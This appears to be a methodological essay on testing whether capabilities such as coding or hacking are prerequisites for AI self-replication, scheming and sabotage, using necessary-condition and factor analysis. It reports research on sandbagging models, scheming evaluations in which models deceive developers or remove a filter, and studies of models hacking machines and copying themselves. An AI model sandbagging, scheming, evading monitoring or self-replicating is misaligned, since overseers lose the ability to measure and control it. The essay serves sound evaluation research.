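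Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz set a slightly higher minimum than Dion. Hug reports that they would reject a claim of necessity supported by fewer than seven cases, even with no counterexamples. Hug applies this to a study that explained welfare states by three separate routes. At seven cases per route, the study would have needed 21 cases, but it had 15.

Dion also warns against selecting cases by the precursor, which is an easy mistake to make with AI models. A coding test costs less than a replication trial, so a developer might run the trial only on models that have passed the coding test. The developer would then find no models that can replicate without passing the coding test, because it never ran the trial on models that failed.

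Comparing cases with and without the outcome doesn't reliably separate real prerequisites from false ones. In Dion's examples, oxygen is necessary for a presidential election, but a comparison would reject it because oxygen is also present in years without one. Election-night television programmes would wrongly count as a prerequisite because they appear only on election nights. Dion recommends choosing cases that share the outcome but differ as much as possible in other ways. For replication, this means choosing models that replicate but have different developers, training data and scaffolds. If they are all good at coding, a common background is a less likely explanation.

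Seawright (2002), in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, disagreed with Dion, arguing that every case in a carefully defined population is informative, including those without the outcome. In a reanalysis of two well-known studies, sampling from all cases gave more confidence in the hypothesis than sampling only cases with the outcome.

Clarke (2002), in *The Reverend and the Ravens*, connected the dispute with an old philosophical puzzle. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a white shoe seems to support it. Likewise, a model that can neither code nor replicate seems to support the claim that replication requires coding. Bayesians usually answer that the shoe does support the claim about ravens, but only very slightly, because there are far more non-black things than ravens. Clarke objected that Seawright's account relied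 on an assumption no Bayesian would make.

Models that can't code are more useful evidence here than white shoes are in the raven paradox, because they don't vastly outnumber the models that replicate. In the coding table, 30 of the 40 models could code, and all 12 that replicated were among them. If the two skills were unrelated, twelve randomly chosen replicators would all be coders 3.2% of the time, and ten randomly chosen non-coders would all fail to replicate 2.8% of the time. The two groups therefore provide about equally strong evidence, but they can't be counted as separate evidence because they come from the same table.

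Dul accepts both ways of selecting cases and describes a study that used them together. The study examined why some Japanese prime ministers visited the controversial Yasukuni Shrine. Its three proposed necessary conditions were a conservative ruling party, a popular government and a perceived threat from China. All three were present in the five cases with a visit. The other 17 cabinets, under which there was no visit, each lacked at least one.

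Another reason to study models that lack the precursor is that evaluators hope to clear them. If ten non-coders all fail to replicate, the 95% upper bound on the share of non-coders that can replicate is 26%. As with a ceiling line, the best models to test are otherwise strong ones, and evaluators should give them ready-made installation scripts or a helpful person to work with. If these models are more likely to replicate than other non-coders, a bound that holds for them also holds for the rest, even though they aren't a random sample.

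### When the scores are wrong

In the counts so far, we have assumed that every score is correct. A test can misclassify a model in four ways, two of which hide a counterexample.

| Error | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The test misses a precursor that a dangerous model has | False counterexample |
| The test credits a dangerous model with a precursor it lacks | Hidden counterexample |
| The trial misses the target in a model without the precursor | Hidden counterexample |
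| The trial credits a model with the target when it has neither capability | False counterexample |

Suppose that ten models can replicate and all ten can code, but the coding test misses the skill 10% of the time. The probability that at least one model looks like a counterexample is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. A rule that rejects a prerequisite after a single counterexample would then wrongly reject the claim that replication requires coding about two times out of three.

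One response is to use Braumoeller and Goertz's test, under which the claim stands if measurement error could explain the exceptions. But when the exception might be a dangerous model, it is safer to test that model again. If the errors on the two tests are independent, a second test cuts the chance of missing the skill to 1%, and the chance of at least one false counterexample among the ten models to just under 10%. The second test must differ from the first, because a model that fails because of the answer format will probably fail again if the format is the same.

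Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists several sources of error besides a benchmark's sensitivity to wording. People sometimes mark the wrong answer as correct. *Shared Item-Level Error* reports that an audit of its own answer key flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible mistakes. Kearns also describes contamination, where a model has seen the test questions during training and can answer from memory. Contamination is the most worrying error for a prerequisite claim because it can hide counterexamples. If a replicating model that could not code had memorised a coding benchmark, it would be counted as able to code, and nobody would notice that it contradicted the claim.

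Failing to detect the target capability can be just as serious, particularly if it happens more often with models that lack the precursor. This could happen because models that code badly may depend more on a good scaffold. Suppose a trial detects replication in 90% of the models that can both replicate and code, but in only 30% of those that can replicate but not code. Evaluators find ten replicating models, all of which can code. The earlier bound of 26% then applies only to the models the trial detects. Among all models that can replicate, the share that can't code could be as high as 51%. If the trial had missed the same share of both groups, the bound would have stayed at 26%.

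Replication trials can miss the capability because of poor elicitation or because a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team examined the models' outputs, internal workings and response to further training, but couldn't reliably tell which ones were sandbagging.

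The auditors in the experiment had more success recovering the hidden ability. Better prompts didn't do so reliably, but further training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models to full performance. This training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. It also means that ordinary testing had underestimated some of the honest models.

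Someone testing a prerequisite claim doesn't have to tell the two cases apart. If a model that can't code starts to replicate after further training, the evaluator should first check whether the training also taught it to code. If the model still can't code, it is a counterexample to the claim, whatever the reason it failed to replicate before. Evaluators could therefore focus this kind of elicitation on models that seem to lack the precursor. They would need access to the weights and a correct demonstration of the dangerous task, and a demonstration is much harder to produce for a full replication than for a quiz question.

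The experiment doesn't show how often models underperform deliberately in practice, because the researchers built the behaviour into their models. It also doesn't show that training would work as well on a model that had learned to hide its abilities in some other way. If a model could code and replicate but held back on both the coding test and the replication trial, evaluators would record it as unable to do either and count it as evidence that models without coding skill are safe.

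## General capability as a rival explanation

A corner can also be empty because strong models are good at almost everything and weak models are bad at almost everything. This is why legal translation looked like a prerequisite for replication in the first invented table, and it is the main rival explanation for any prerequisite claim based on benchmark scores. Testing more models, and testing them better, makes it less likely that an empty corner comes from chance or faulty scores, but it doesn't rule out general capability as the cause.

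### When one ability drives every score

Suppose each model has a single hidden ability level, θ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model passes a hacking test, X, if its θ is above 1, and a replication trial, Y, if its θ is above 2. Out of 1,000 models, about 159 would pass X and 23 would pass Y.

| | Fails X | Passes X |
|---|---|---|
| Passes Y | 0 | 23 |
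| Fails Y | 841 | 136 |

Hacking contributes nothing to replication here, because θ alone determines whether a model passes Y. A model with a θ of 2.5 that lost its ability to hack would still replicate. Yet the upper-left cell is empty, and the usual measures all support the claim that replication requires hacking. Consistency is 23/23 = 1.00, relevance is 841/977 = 0.86, and NCA's effect size and the probability of necessity are both 1. A permutation test would reject chance with a tiny p-value.

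Testing more models would never fill the empty cell. Any test with a pass mark at θ = 1 would give the same table as X, whether or not it measured hacking. Every easier test looks like a prerequisite for every harder one, so ten tests of different difficulty would produce 45 false prerequisites.

One unusual model would expose the error. Suppose a developer trains a weak model, with a θ of 0, only on replication tasks, and this adds 2.5 points to its Y. The model passes the replication trial but fails the hacking test, so it is a counterexample. NCA's effect size falls from 1 to 0, but consistency falls only to 23/24, or about 0.96, which is still above QCA's usual threshold of 0.9.

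If replication required hacking, nobody could build a model that can replicate but not hack. Training a model only on replication would either fail or also teach it to hack. The absence of such models from the evaluation data is therefore much stronger evidence that replication requires hacking if developers have tried to build one and failed than if nobody has tried.

Playing Go well does not require the ability to hold a conversation. Every professional Go player has that ability, however, so data from people alone could make it look like a prerequisite. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a specialised program, was superhuman at Go but no use for anything else, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

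### How much of the scores one factor explains

Factor analysis, a technique from research on human intelligence, estimates how far a few hidden variables could account for the correlations among many tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied it to 29 language models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance, and they concluded that the models' capabilities were not monolithic. But the reasoning and comprehension factors had a correlation of 0.51, and the statistical model fitted poorly, as the researchers expected with so few language models. Kearns describes a later study in which a two-factor model fitted acceptably. Every benchmark loaded heavily on one of the factors, which the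 researchers named "Artificial General Ability".

Newer datasets mostly show one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a set of frontier models and cites 72% from an analysis by Kearns. Since the pattern also appears among frontier models, it probably doesn't come only from comparing very weak models with very strong ones.

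Epoch AI, a research group that combines 39 benchmarks into a single index, found a smaller share, about half the variance, in the first principal component. This component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much variance as possible, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. Epoch AI had to fill gaps in the table with estimates from similar models, which may have affected the exact share.

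Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used data on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, including their answers to individual questions. They compared six possible structures and chose one in which each answer depends on a general factor and a second factor specific to the benchmark. The general factor rose with model size, and this relationship was very stable (reliability 0.97 out of 1). After they accounted for the general factor, size made little difference to most of the benchmark-specific factors. The main exception was MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. Larger models' higher scores on most of these benchmarks therefore mainly reflect general capability.

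Most of this evidence concerns ordinary skills, so it doesn't show how closely replication or sabotage follows the general factor. Pan and colleagues' correlation gives some idea for replication, since it means that a model's overall benchmark average accounts for about 48% of the variance in replication success.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the shared factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

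If the link between the two skills is deep, no developer could make a model that replicates but fails an easier hacking test. A low hacking score would then rule out replication, even though hacking isn't what makes replication possible. If the link is contingent, no such model has appeared only because developers have worked on both skills, and any of them could stop working on one. Epoch AI sees some evidence for the contingent explanation, mainly because developers invest heavily in specialised training data.

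### The range that correlation can explain

A factor that explains 75% of the variance is weaker than the perfect θ of the example, so a few models will fall in the corner. If θ accounts for 75% of the variance in each score and the remainders are independent, X and Y have a correlation of 0.75. With the pass marks still one and two standard deviations above the mean, about 87% of the models that pass Y will also pass X. In about half of all samples with five replicating models, all five will be able to hack. If the two scores were unrelated, this would happen in about one in 10,000 such samples.

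It would take 21 replicating models, all able to hack, to bring the probability below 5%. With unrelated scores, two would be enough.

In *Adding some rigor to Necessary Condition Analysis* (2026), Sorjonen and colleagues propose comparing an effect with chance and also with an estimated "range of spuriousness", the effect sizes to expect from the correlation between X and Y alone. They argue that only an effect above this range supports a claim of necessity. Of the 25 published effects they examined, 20 fell within the range.

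The eight invented models from the ceiling analysis show how much this changes. Their hacking and replication scores have a correlation of 0.92. If the models had the same order on both tests, as they would with a perfect general factor, d would be 0.68, the highest value possible with these scores. The actual replication order differs only by two swaps, one between models 4 and 5 and one between models 6 and 7. Swapping any two separate pairs of neighbours in the perfect order gives a d between 0.61 and 0.67. The observed d of 0.64 is therefore what a slightly noisy general factor would produce, even though the permutation test gave a p-value of about 0.001.

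For real models, an evaluator could estimate the range by simulation. They would fit a single factor to the scores, generate thousands of artificial tables in which this factor is the only link between X and Y, and calculate d for each. Each artificial table should have the same number of models as the real one and the same distribution of each score, since skewed scores alone can leave a corner empty. If many of the real models share a base model, the simulation should reproduce that too. A real d that exceeds 95% of the simulated values is hard to explain by general capability alone.

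A d within the range doesn't refute the claim, because a real requirement also produces a correlation. ERIM simulated 100 cases under a true ceiling, Y ≤ 0.4 + X, and obtained a correlation of 0.38. A simulation in which X raised Y on average, with no ceiling, gave 0.34. Some of the 20 published effects may therefore reflect real requirements, but their size is no reason to prefer that explanation to an ordinary correlation.

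### Whether an omitted variable can bias a ceiling

Supporters of NCA would reply that the method doesn't need to control for general capability. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *NCA FAQs*, leaving out other variables doesn't affect a true necessary condition, because it operates independently of the rest of the causal structure.

This is correct for true requirements, but evaluators don't know whether they have found one. In the one-factor example there is no requirement, and the omitted θ accounts for the whole empty corner. According to the FAQs, if someone can name an omitted variable that better explains the relationship, the theory is imperfect and the analyst has to change it. Dul also considers a relationship spurious when another explanation is clearly more credible.

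Dul and Sorjonen therefore both accept that the corner can be empty for reasons other than a requirement. The main difference is that Sorjonen and colleagues deal with this by adding a statistical comparison, while Dul relies on the theory that the analyst sets out before collecting data. That theory has to explain why a case without the condition can't have the outcome and why nothing else can take the condition's place.

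Requiring a theory of why a capability is a prerequisite would rule out legal translation, since nobody can explain why a model would need it to replicate. This requirement helps less with hacking, because there is a plausible explanation of why replication would require it, whether or not it does. Evaluators choose candidate precursors because they sound relevant, so most of the false ones will also have a plausible explanation.

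Dul's argument about omitted variables also requires a sample that includes models with strong general capability but a weak precursor, and the general factor makes these rare. If the general factor explains 75% of the variance in the precursor score, and the rest is normally distributed, only about 2.3% of models will score a full standard deviation below what their general capability predicts. That is three or four models in a dataset of 156, and on average fewer than one among the 16 most capable.

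Most collections of benchmark results are also convenience samples of whichever models developers released and somebody tested. Dul warns that such samples can bias effect sizes and invalidate p-values. Hardy and colleagues note that many leaderboard entries are adapted, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so even 4,000 entries give far fewer than 4,000 independent chances of finding an uneven model. Published model scores therefore don't meet Dul's condition, at least for capabilities that only the strongest models have.

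### Placebo precursors

An evaluator can also check a proposed precursor against placebos, which are tests that are unrelated to the target but depend just as much on general capability. Legal translation would serve as a placebo if the target were hacking. If a placebo can't affect the outcome, any apparent effect must come from a confounder. *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*, a 2023 paper on causal inference, analyses the general method.

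The placebo has to be as difficult as the precursor, because passing an easier test tends to look necessary for passing a harder one. If half of all models pass the hacking test, the evaluator can set the pass mark on the translation test so that half pass it too. The two tests should also depend about equally on the general factor. If translation depends on it less, hacking will look like a prerequisite even when it isn't one.

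With 19 well-matched placebos, the comparison becomes a simple significance test. If hacking is not special, it has a 1 in 20 chance of leaving the emptiest corner of the twenty tests. A tie for emptiest doesn't count, and ties are likely when few models replicate.

Few placebos are perfect. For example, translating legal documents requires keeping track of long texts, which might itself help a model replicate. The comparison would then understate hacking's effect on replication. The 2023 paper allows for imperfect placebos, but investigators have to state how imperfect the placebo might be, or how strong the confounding is for the placebo compared with hacking.

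For example, suppose that each extra point on hacking is associated with 0.5 extra points on replication, and each extra point on translation with 0.4. If translation has no real effect and general capability inflates both figures equally, hacking has a real effect of 0.1. If general capability inflates the hacking figure 1.25 times as much as the translation figure, hacking has no real effect. These are average effects. To test for necessity, the evaluator would compare corners instead, but the conclusion would still depend on how well the placebo (translation) matches the precursor (hacking).

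A placebo can also replace the target behaviour, for example a hard mathematics test in place of replication. If models that are weak at hacking succeed as rarely on the mathematics test as they do at replication, hacking ability is probably just an indicator of a strong model.

### Uneven models and models with the same base

Simulations and placebos help evaluators judge a corner that is already empty, but evaluators can also look for models likely to fill it. Epoch AI found a weaker second component in its data. Models scored highly on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness" and suspects that it reflects Anthropic's priorities.

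Models like these could show whether advanced mathematics is a prerequisite for operating a computer. They are less useful for testing whether hacking is a prerequisite for replication, because both are agentic tasks and a developer who concentrates on agents will probably improve both.

Training can also make models uneven in other ways. Hardy and colleagues found that models using a chat template, a format for instructions and replies, did much better on the factor specific to IFEval, which tests instruction following. They tended to do worse on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests a looser kind of reasoning. One skill can therefore improve while another declines, and an evaluator who can't find a suitable uneven model might be able to train one.

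Evaluators can also compare models that have the same general capability but different hacking scores. The measure of general capability has to exclude the hacking test, or they will remove part of the difference that matters. It also has to be accurate for the strongest models, which is difficult. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the leaderboard by their general factor, only one model from the original top 1% remained there, although the broader order was fairly stable.

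Comparing models built from the same base model controls for several differences at once, because they usually share an architecture and much of their training data. But the people who adapt a base model also affect its scores. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, contributors accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores and architecture for about 4%. This kind of comparison also can't test a precursor that all the models learned during initial training. If every version of a base model can hack, comparing them can't show whether a model that can't hack could replicate.

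### A causal order among benchmark scores

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) controlled for the base model when analysing more than 1,500 models' scores on six benchmarks. The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hardy and colleagues also used. Causal representation learning is used to infer hidden variables, and the causal links between them, from observed data. Jin and colleagues treated benchmark scores as linear combinations of a few hidden capabilities, and the base model as a common cause of those capabilities. They found three capabilities, with general problem-solving first in the causal order, followed by instruction following and then mathematical reasoning.

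This approach avoids retraining many models, but the causal order it infers depends on its assumptions. One is that controlling for the base model removes the confounding. But a contributor with good training data might improve both instruction following and mathematics without either improving the other. Hardy and colleagues found that models using a chat template did better on the factors specific to IFEval and to MATH. This would happen if instruction following helped with mathematics, but also if the same training improved both.

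The capabilities themselves are uncertain too. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025), which develops a related method, notes that the data identify the hidden variables and their causal graph only up to an equivalence class, so several sets of variables and links can fit equally well. "General problem-solving" is the researchers' interpretation of one such variable. Hardy and colleagues described scores from the same leaderboard using a general factor and independent benchmark-specific factors, with no causal links between them.

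Even if the order is right, instruction following may not be a prerequisite for mathematics. In a linear model, each capability adds to the next on average, and other strengths can make up for a weakness. Suppose each point of instruction following adds half a point to an AI model's mathematics score. An AI model that is two points worse at following instructions loses one point in mathematics, but it can regain that point if something else makes it better at mathematics. ERIM makes the same argument about regression, where X isn't necessary because the terms are added together and a large enough error term can compensate for a low X.

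A method that assumes linear effects can't establish a prerequisite, because it assumes that other strengths can always make up for a missing capability. An evaluator could instead take models built on the same base model and check whether any that follow instructions badly still do well at mathematics. If some do, instruction following may help with mathematics but isn't required. If none do, it could be a prerequisite, and a more direct test would be to remove it from a model that has both skills and check whether the model can still do mathematics.

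## Tests of proposed prerequisites on real models

Evaluators have proposed prerequisites for scheming, autonomous replication and sabotage. Tests on real models provide some evidence about the first two, although most of those tests had another purpose, such as measuring progress. There is much less evidence about sabotage.

### A back-test of scheming precursors

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examines whether the organisation's tests for precursors of scheming would have predicted the results of its later tests for scheming. In May 2024, Apollo's researchers built tests for two skills they considered necessary components of scheming and used them to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o. That December, they published tests for scheming itself. They then ran both sets of tests on the same 22 models.

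One of the two skills was self-reasoning, or reasoning about one's own situation. In one test, a model must write an email containing a mild swearword, but a filter scrambles such words in everything the model writes. To succeed, the model must notice the filter and take the word off the blocked list. The other skill was theory of mind, or keeping track of what someone else knows. In one of these tests, a model orders supplies for a party where the user will learn the sex of their baby. The model has read the doctor's result and must keep the user from seeing it, partly by deleting two emails.

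In the scheming tests, a model received a goal and then discovered that its developers or users wanted something else. The researchers recorded whether the model deceived or undermined its developers or users to pursue the goal.

Every test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, which differed in how much help the model received. In the filter test, the easy version gave the model an explanation of the filter and the location of the blocked list, while the hard version gave neither. Each model ran as a simple agent and attempted each test 100 times. With that many attempts, a measured success rate of 30% has a standard error of less than five percentage points, so random variation between attempts wasn't the main difficulty.

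The researchers first compared the precursor and scheming scores with a published measure of general capability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursors and 0.412 for scheming, and only the first was statistically significant. General capability therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the precursor scores (0.816²). If it were the only link between the precursors and scheming, their correlation would be about 0.816 × 0.412 = 0.34, and the precursors would explain 11% of the variance in scheming. The researchers found that precursor scores were indeed poor linear predictors of scheming scores, though the easy versions predicted them better than the medium and hard ones.

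They then tested whether the precursors could serve as an alarm for scheming. They wanted to support claims such as "no model averages only 0.3 on the precursors but scores above 0.1 on scheming". For each difficulty, they tried ten thresholds for the precursors and ten for scheming, making 100 pairs. A miss is a model that passes the scheming threshold but not the precursor threshold. A false alarm is a model that passes the precursor threshold but not the scheming threshold.

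Some pairs had few misses, but these pairs were often almost trivial. One example set the scheming threshold at 0.85, which few models reach, so few misses were possible. With 300 pairs, some would also have few misses by chance. Many pairs had misses when the precursor threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold. Apollo Research concluded that the error rates would be unacceptable in a high-risk case.

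Precursors should give early warning, so the researchers expected models to score higher on them than on scheming. This was mostly true of the easy and medium versions of the precursors but not of the hard ones, which the researchers describe as neutral or actively misleading.

### Which of these results bear on necessity

A precursor can be necessary for scheming even if scores on it don't predict scheming. Suppose all 22 models had enough self-reasoning to scheme and differed only in how readily they did it. Their self-reasoning scores wouldn't predict scheming, even if a model without that skill couldn't scheme. The poor linear predictions therefore aren't evidence against necessity. Neither are the false alarms, since a model can have one required capability and still not scheme.

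Whether a miss is a counterexample depends on how low the model's precursor score is. Suppose two hypothetical models both score 0.40 on scheming, but one has a precursor score of 0.45 and the other 0.05. With thresholds of 0.5 for the precursor and 0.3 for scheming, both count as misses. The first shows only that the precursor threshold was too high, and it would no longer be a miss if the threshold were lowered to 0.4. The second model schemed with almost none of the supposed prerequisite. A miss rate doesn't separate the two cases, and a precursor threshold at or above the scheming threshold will count many models of the first kind as misses.

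The precursor score is also an average over several tests, so a high score on one can hide a low score on another. If scheming requires self-reasoning but not theory of mind, a model could score 1 on self-reasoning and 0 on theory of mind, average 0.5, and still scheme. This would contradict only the claim that theory of mind is necessary. To test necessity, the evaluator should plot each skill separately.

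One of Apollo Research's two main reservations about its own tests is that the scheming tests mix capability with propensity, so a model that could scheme may score low because it doesn't tend to. In Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, the released version of Claude Opus 4 schemed significantly less than a pre-deployment version, and it is unlikely that the model had become less capable in between. This reservation helps explain the weak correlations and the false alarms, but it can't explain the misses. A model that schemed was able to, so mixing capability with propensity can only hide counterexamples.

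The other reservation does apply to the misses. Many of the hard precursor tasks depend on one unexpected insight. In the filter test, the model has to detect that something is changing its output. This almost never happens in ordinary use, so even very capable models often don't check and score zero, though they may be quite good at reasoning about themselves. The hard precursor tasks gave no help at all, while the hard scheming prompts still included an instruction to achieve the goal at all costs. This difference could easily produce models with a low precursor score and a higher scheming score.

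An evaluator could check this with existing scores by looking at how the models that schemed on the hard version did on the easy precursor tests. If they solve the filter task after being told about the filter, they have at least some of the skill, and their zeros on the hard version are test errors. If they fail even with the hint, they are much better candidates for counterexamples. The evaluator should also read the transcripts of the scheming runs. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* argues that quick automated measures of scheming make errors that don't average out and that people find only by reading what the model did.

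Apollo's results are good evidence that these particular tests would have failed to warn of scheming, but they don't show whether scheming requires self-reasoning or theory of mind. Researchers also haven't agreed on what scheming requires. Meinke (2025), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, lists goal-directedness, situational awareness and the ability to conclude that deception serves one's goals. The list omits theory of mind, which half of Apollo's precursor tests had focused on.

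The precursor scores correlate so closely with general capability that even a perfect result would have been ambiguous. Apollo Research recommends that evaluators try to test the dangerous capability directly before deciding to build a precursor test.

### The components of autonomous replication

Evaluators have scored the parts of autonomous replication separately and run some tests of the whole. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a benchmark that divides replication into obtaining computing power, obtaining the model's weights, installing a copy, and keeping that copy running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money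 and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines.

The UK AI Security Institute describes the skills tested in RepliBench as prerequisites for evading human control. But RepliBench scores these skills separately and doesn't test complete replication, so its results can't show whether a model that fails at one skill could still replicate. Finding out requires a test of complete replication, as well as an analysis of whether each skill is actually required, required by definition, or replaceable.

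A copy has to run on some computer, so replication by definition requires access to computing power. Buying that access is a separate skill, which RepliBench tests with tasks such as passing a customer identity check and paying a cloud provider. In the Safety Report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues list passing identity checks among the key steps required for replication that models couldn't reliably complete. Three months later, the models in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* replicated onto machines they had broken into, without buying anything or proving an identity. An evaluator who had treated passing identity checks as a prerequisite would have been wrongly reassured.

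The hacking route may have requirements of its own. The researchers told the models which machine to attack, and each machine had one known weakness, no defences and enough graphics processors to run the copy. They suspect that finding such machines on the open internet is the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, but none of their runs tested that skill.

Whether a model must obtain its own weights to self-replicate depends on what counts as a replica. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* defines self-replication as deploying the weights, the application code and the software they run on, which makes the weights a requirement by definition. In their Kubernetes tests, Zhang and colleagues applied that standard only to open models. For closed models, which run on the developer's servers, a replica needed only the agent software and its settings, because it could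 keep calling the original model over the internet. Such a replica is quick to make but stops working if the developer cuts off its access.

The hacking study tested closed models differently. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) explains that the GPT and Claude models had to install Alibaba's Qwen because their own files aren't publicly available. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. That rate measures how well Opus can break into a machine and install a large model there, but not whether it could obtain its own weights, which would probably be the hardest part for a closed model acting alone.

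Persistence, meaning that a copy keeps running, is a prerequisite for replication only under some definitions. *SOCK* (2025), another replication benchmark, criticises earlier tests for omitting persistence and makes it a core criterion. In the hacking study, a run counted as a success as soon as the copy answered a request. The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies, and in one trial Qwen3.6-27B spread to three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody tried to remove the copies, so the trial shows only that a short chain of replication doesn't need persistence. A model that had to keep running for months while people tried to shut it down would need persistence by definition.

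### Complete replications that left out a step

The hacking study also included a table of how often each model reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused. The Claude models were installing Qwen's weights, while the Qwen models were installing their own.

| Model | Runs | Took control of the machine | Moved the weights there | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
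| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Opus 4 took control of the machine every time but seldom produced a working copy. Qwen3.6-27B took control in 58% of runs and produced a copy in 33%, so something other than skill at breaking in limited Opus 4. The comparison is rough because the two models ran with different software. The researchers also attribute many of the later failures to time limits and models running out of working memory.

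A plot of the last column against the third will always have an empty upper-left corner, because this study counts hacking as part of replication. Every point lies on or below the diagonal, so NCA would give an effect size of at least 0.5 on scales from 0 to 1, whatever the models' abilities. To test whether replication requires hacking skill, an evaluator needs a hacking score from a separate test and a replication test that models can pass without hacking.

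Some steps in the study turned out to be replaceable. The Claude and GPT models worked as single agents and produced 49 working copies. The researchers designed the Qwen set-up to use two agents, so the agent that broke in had to start a second one, which did the copying. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B managed this in only half of the runs that got that far. All 29 working copies that the Qwen models made on the first target came from runs that passed through this stage, so the Qwen results alone would make starting a second agent look like a prerequisite for replication.

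Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attacked a second target machine in 114 runs. It gained full control in 107 of them, but only 90 runs completed the login step that the researchers had listed as coming before full control. At least 17 runs therefore gained control without logging in, which the researchers say was possible because this machine's weakness gave direct control. Only ten of the 114 runs ended with a working copy, and it is unclear from the totals whether any of those ten skipped the login.

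If a run succeeds without using a skill, that skill can't be necessary for replication in general, whatever the model would have scored on a test of it. These cases therefore count against the skipped skills as prerequisites, even though nobody had shown that the models lacked those skills, as a usual counterexample would require. Evaluators can find this kind of evidence in the logs of successful runs, and it avoids much of the uncertainty about low scores.

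Refusals can easily make these tables misleading. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of its 124 attempts on the first target. Counting those refusals as failures would have lowered its success rate from 19% to 7%.

### Replication by a model that can do nothing else

A model can replicate with almost none of the skills in RepliBench if its surroundings supply the rest. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) trained a tiny model (about 1.2 million parameters) only to print one short program. The surrounding software runs that program, which trains a new model to print the same program. Replication continued through the three generations Hintze followed, and in each, 14 or 15 of the 20 printed programs were exact copies.

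This model can't hack or rent a computer, and it can't write any program except the one it has memorised. It refutes the literal claim that a language model needs general coding skill to replicate. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, had written the program in advance, and the surrounding software provided the computing power. The tiny model is harmless, and Hintze thinks it is technically and economically infeasible for now for a large model to reproduce by training its own offspring. But a prerequisite claim about replication has to state what the environment provides, or a case like this will refute it.

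Hintze also asked other models to write such a program. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 mostly smaller models run on local computers did. Hintze concludes that writing a self-replicator requires a capable language model. This is an empty-corner argument, with the usual problem that the models that failed were also less capable in general. The local models also ran in a compressed form, which may have reduced their ability.

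One of the nine leading models was Opus 5.5, which had written every replicator in the study. It counts among the models that didn't produce one because its provider's content filter blocked the request. From the results table alone, Opus 5.5 would appear to lack the capability, even though it had demonstrated it most clearly.

Existing models with uneven skills could provide better evidence. The 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes scores for LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks that require tools. QwQ-32B scored 90.0 on LiveCodeBench but only 8.5 on GAIA, while GPT-4o scored 51.0 and 34.6. If models like GPT-4o replicated and models like QwQ-32B didn't, the ability to carry out a long task would seem more likely to be a prerequisite than strong coding.

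### Proposed components of sabotage

For sabotage, researchers have lists of candidate skills but much less evidence. In a 2024 protocol for evaluating autonomous models, METR named as an open question what capabilities a scheming model would need to sabotage an AI developer's work under different assumptions about monitoring. For example, a model may have to predict what a careful reviewer will check, but only if someone reviews its work, so that skill could be a prerequisite at some companies and not at others.

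The Safety Report lists capabilities relevant to loss of control, several of which could plausibly help with sabotage: acting and planning independently, deceiving people, inferring what they believe, recognising tests, and evading monitoring. Bengio and colleagues add that experts disagree on which combination or level of capabilities loss of control would require. Such a list, which comes from thinking through scenarios, gives good reasons to test for these skills but doesn't establish that a model lacking one of them couldn't commit sabotage.

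Some evidence comes from sandbagging, a narrow form of sabotage in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when told to, including open models several generations behind the leading ones, so this behaviour does not require the most advanced general capability. Because they were instructed, however, the models didn't have to decide to underperform or recognise that they were being tested. Sandbagging on a model's own initiative might require both.

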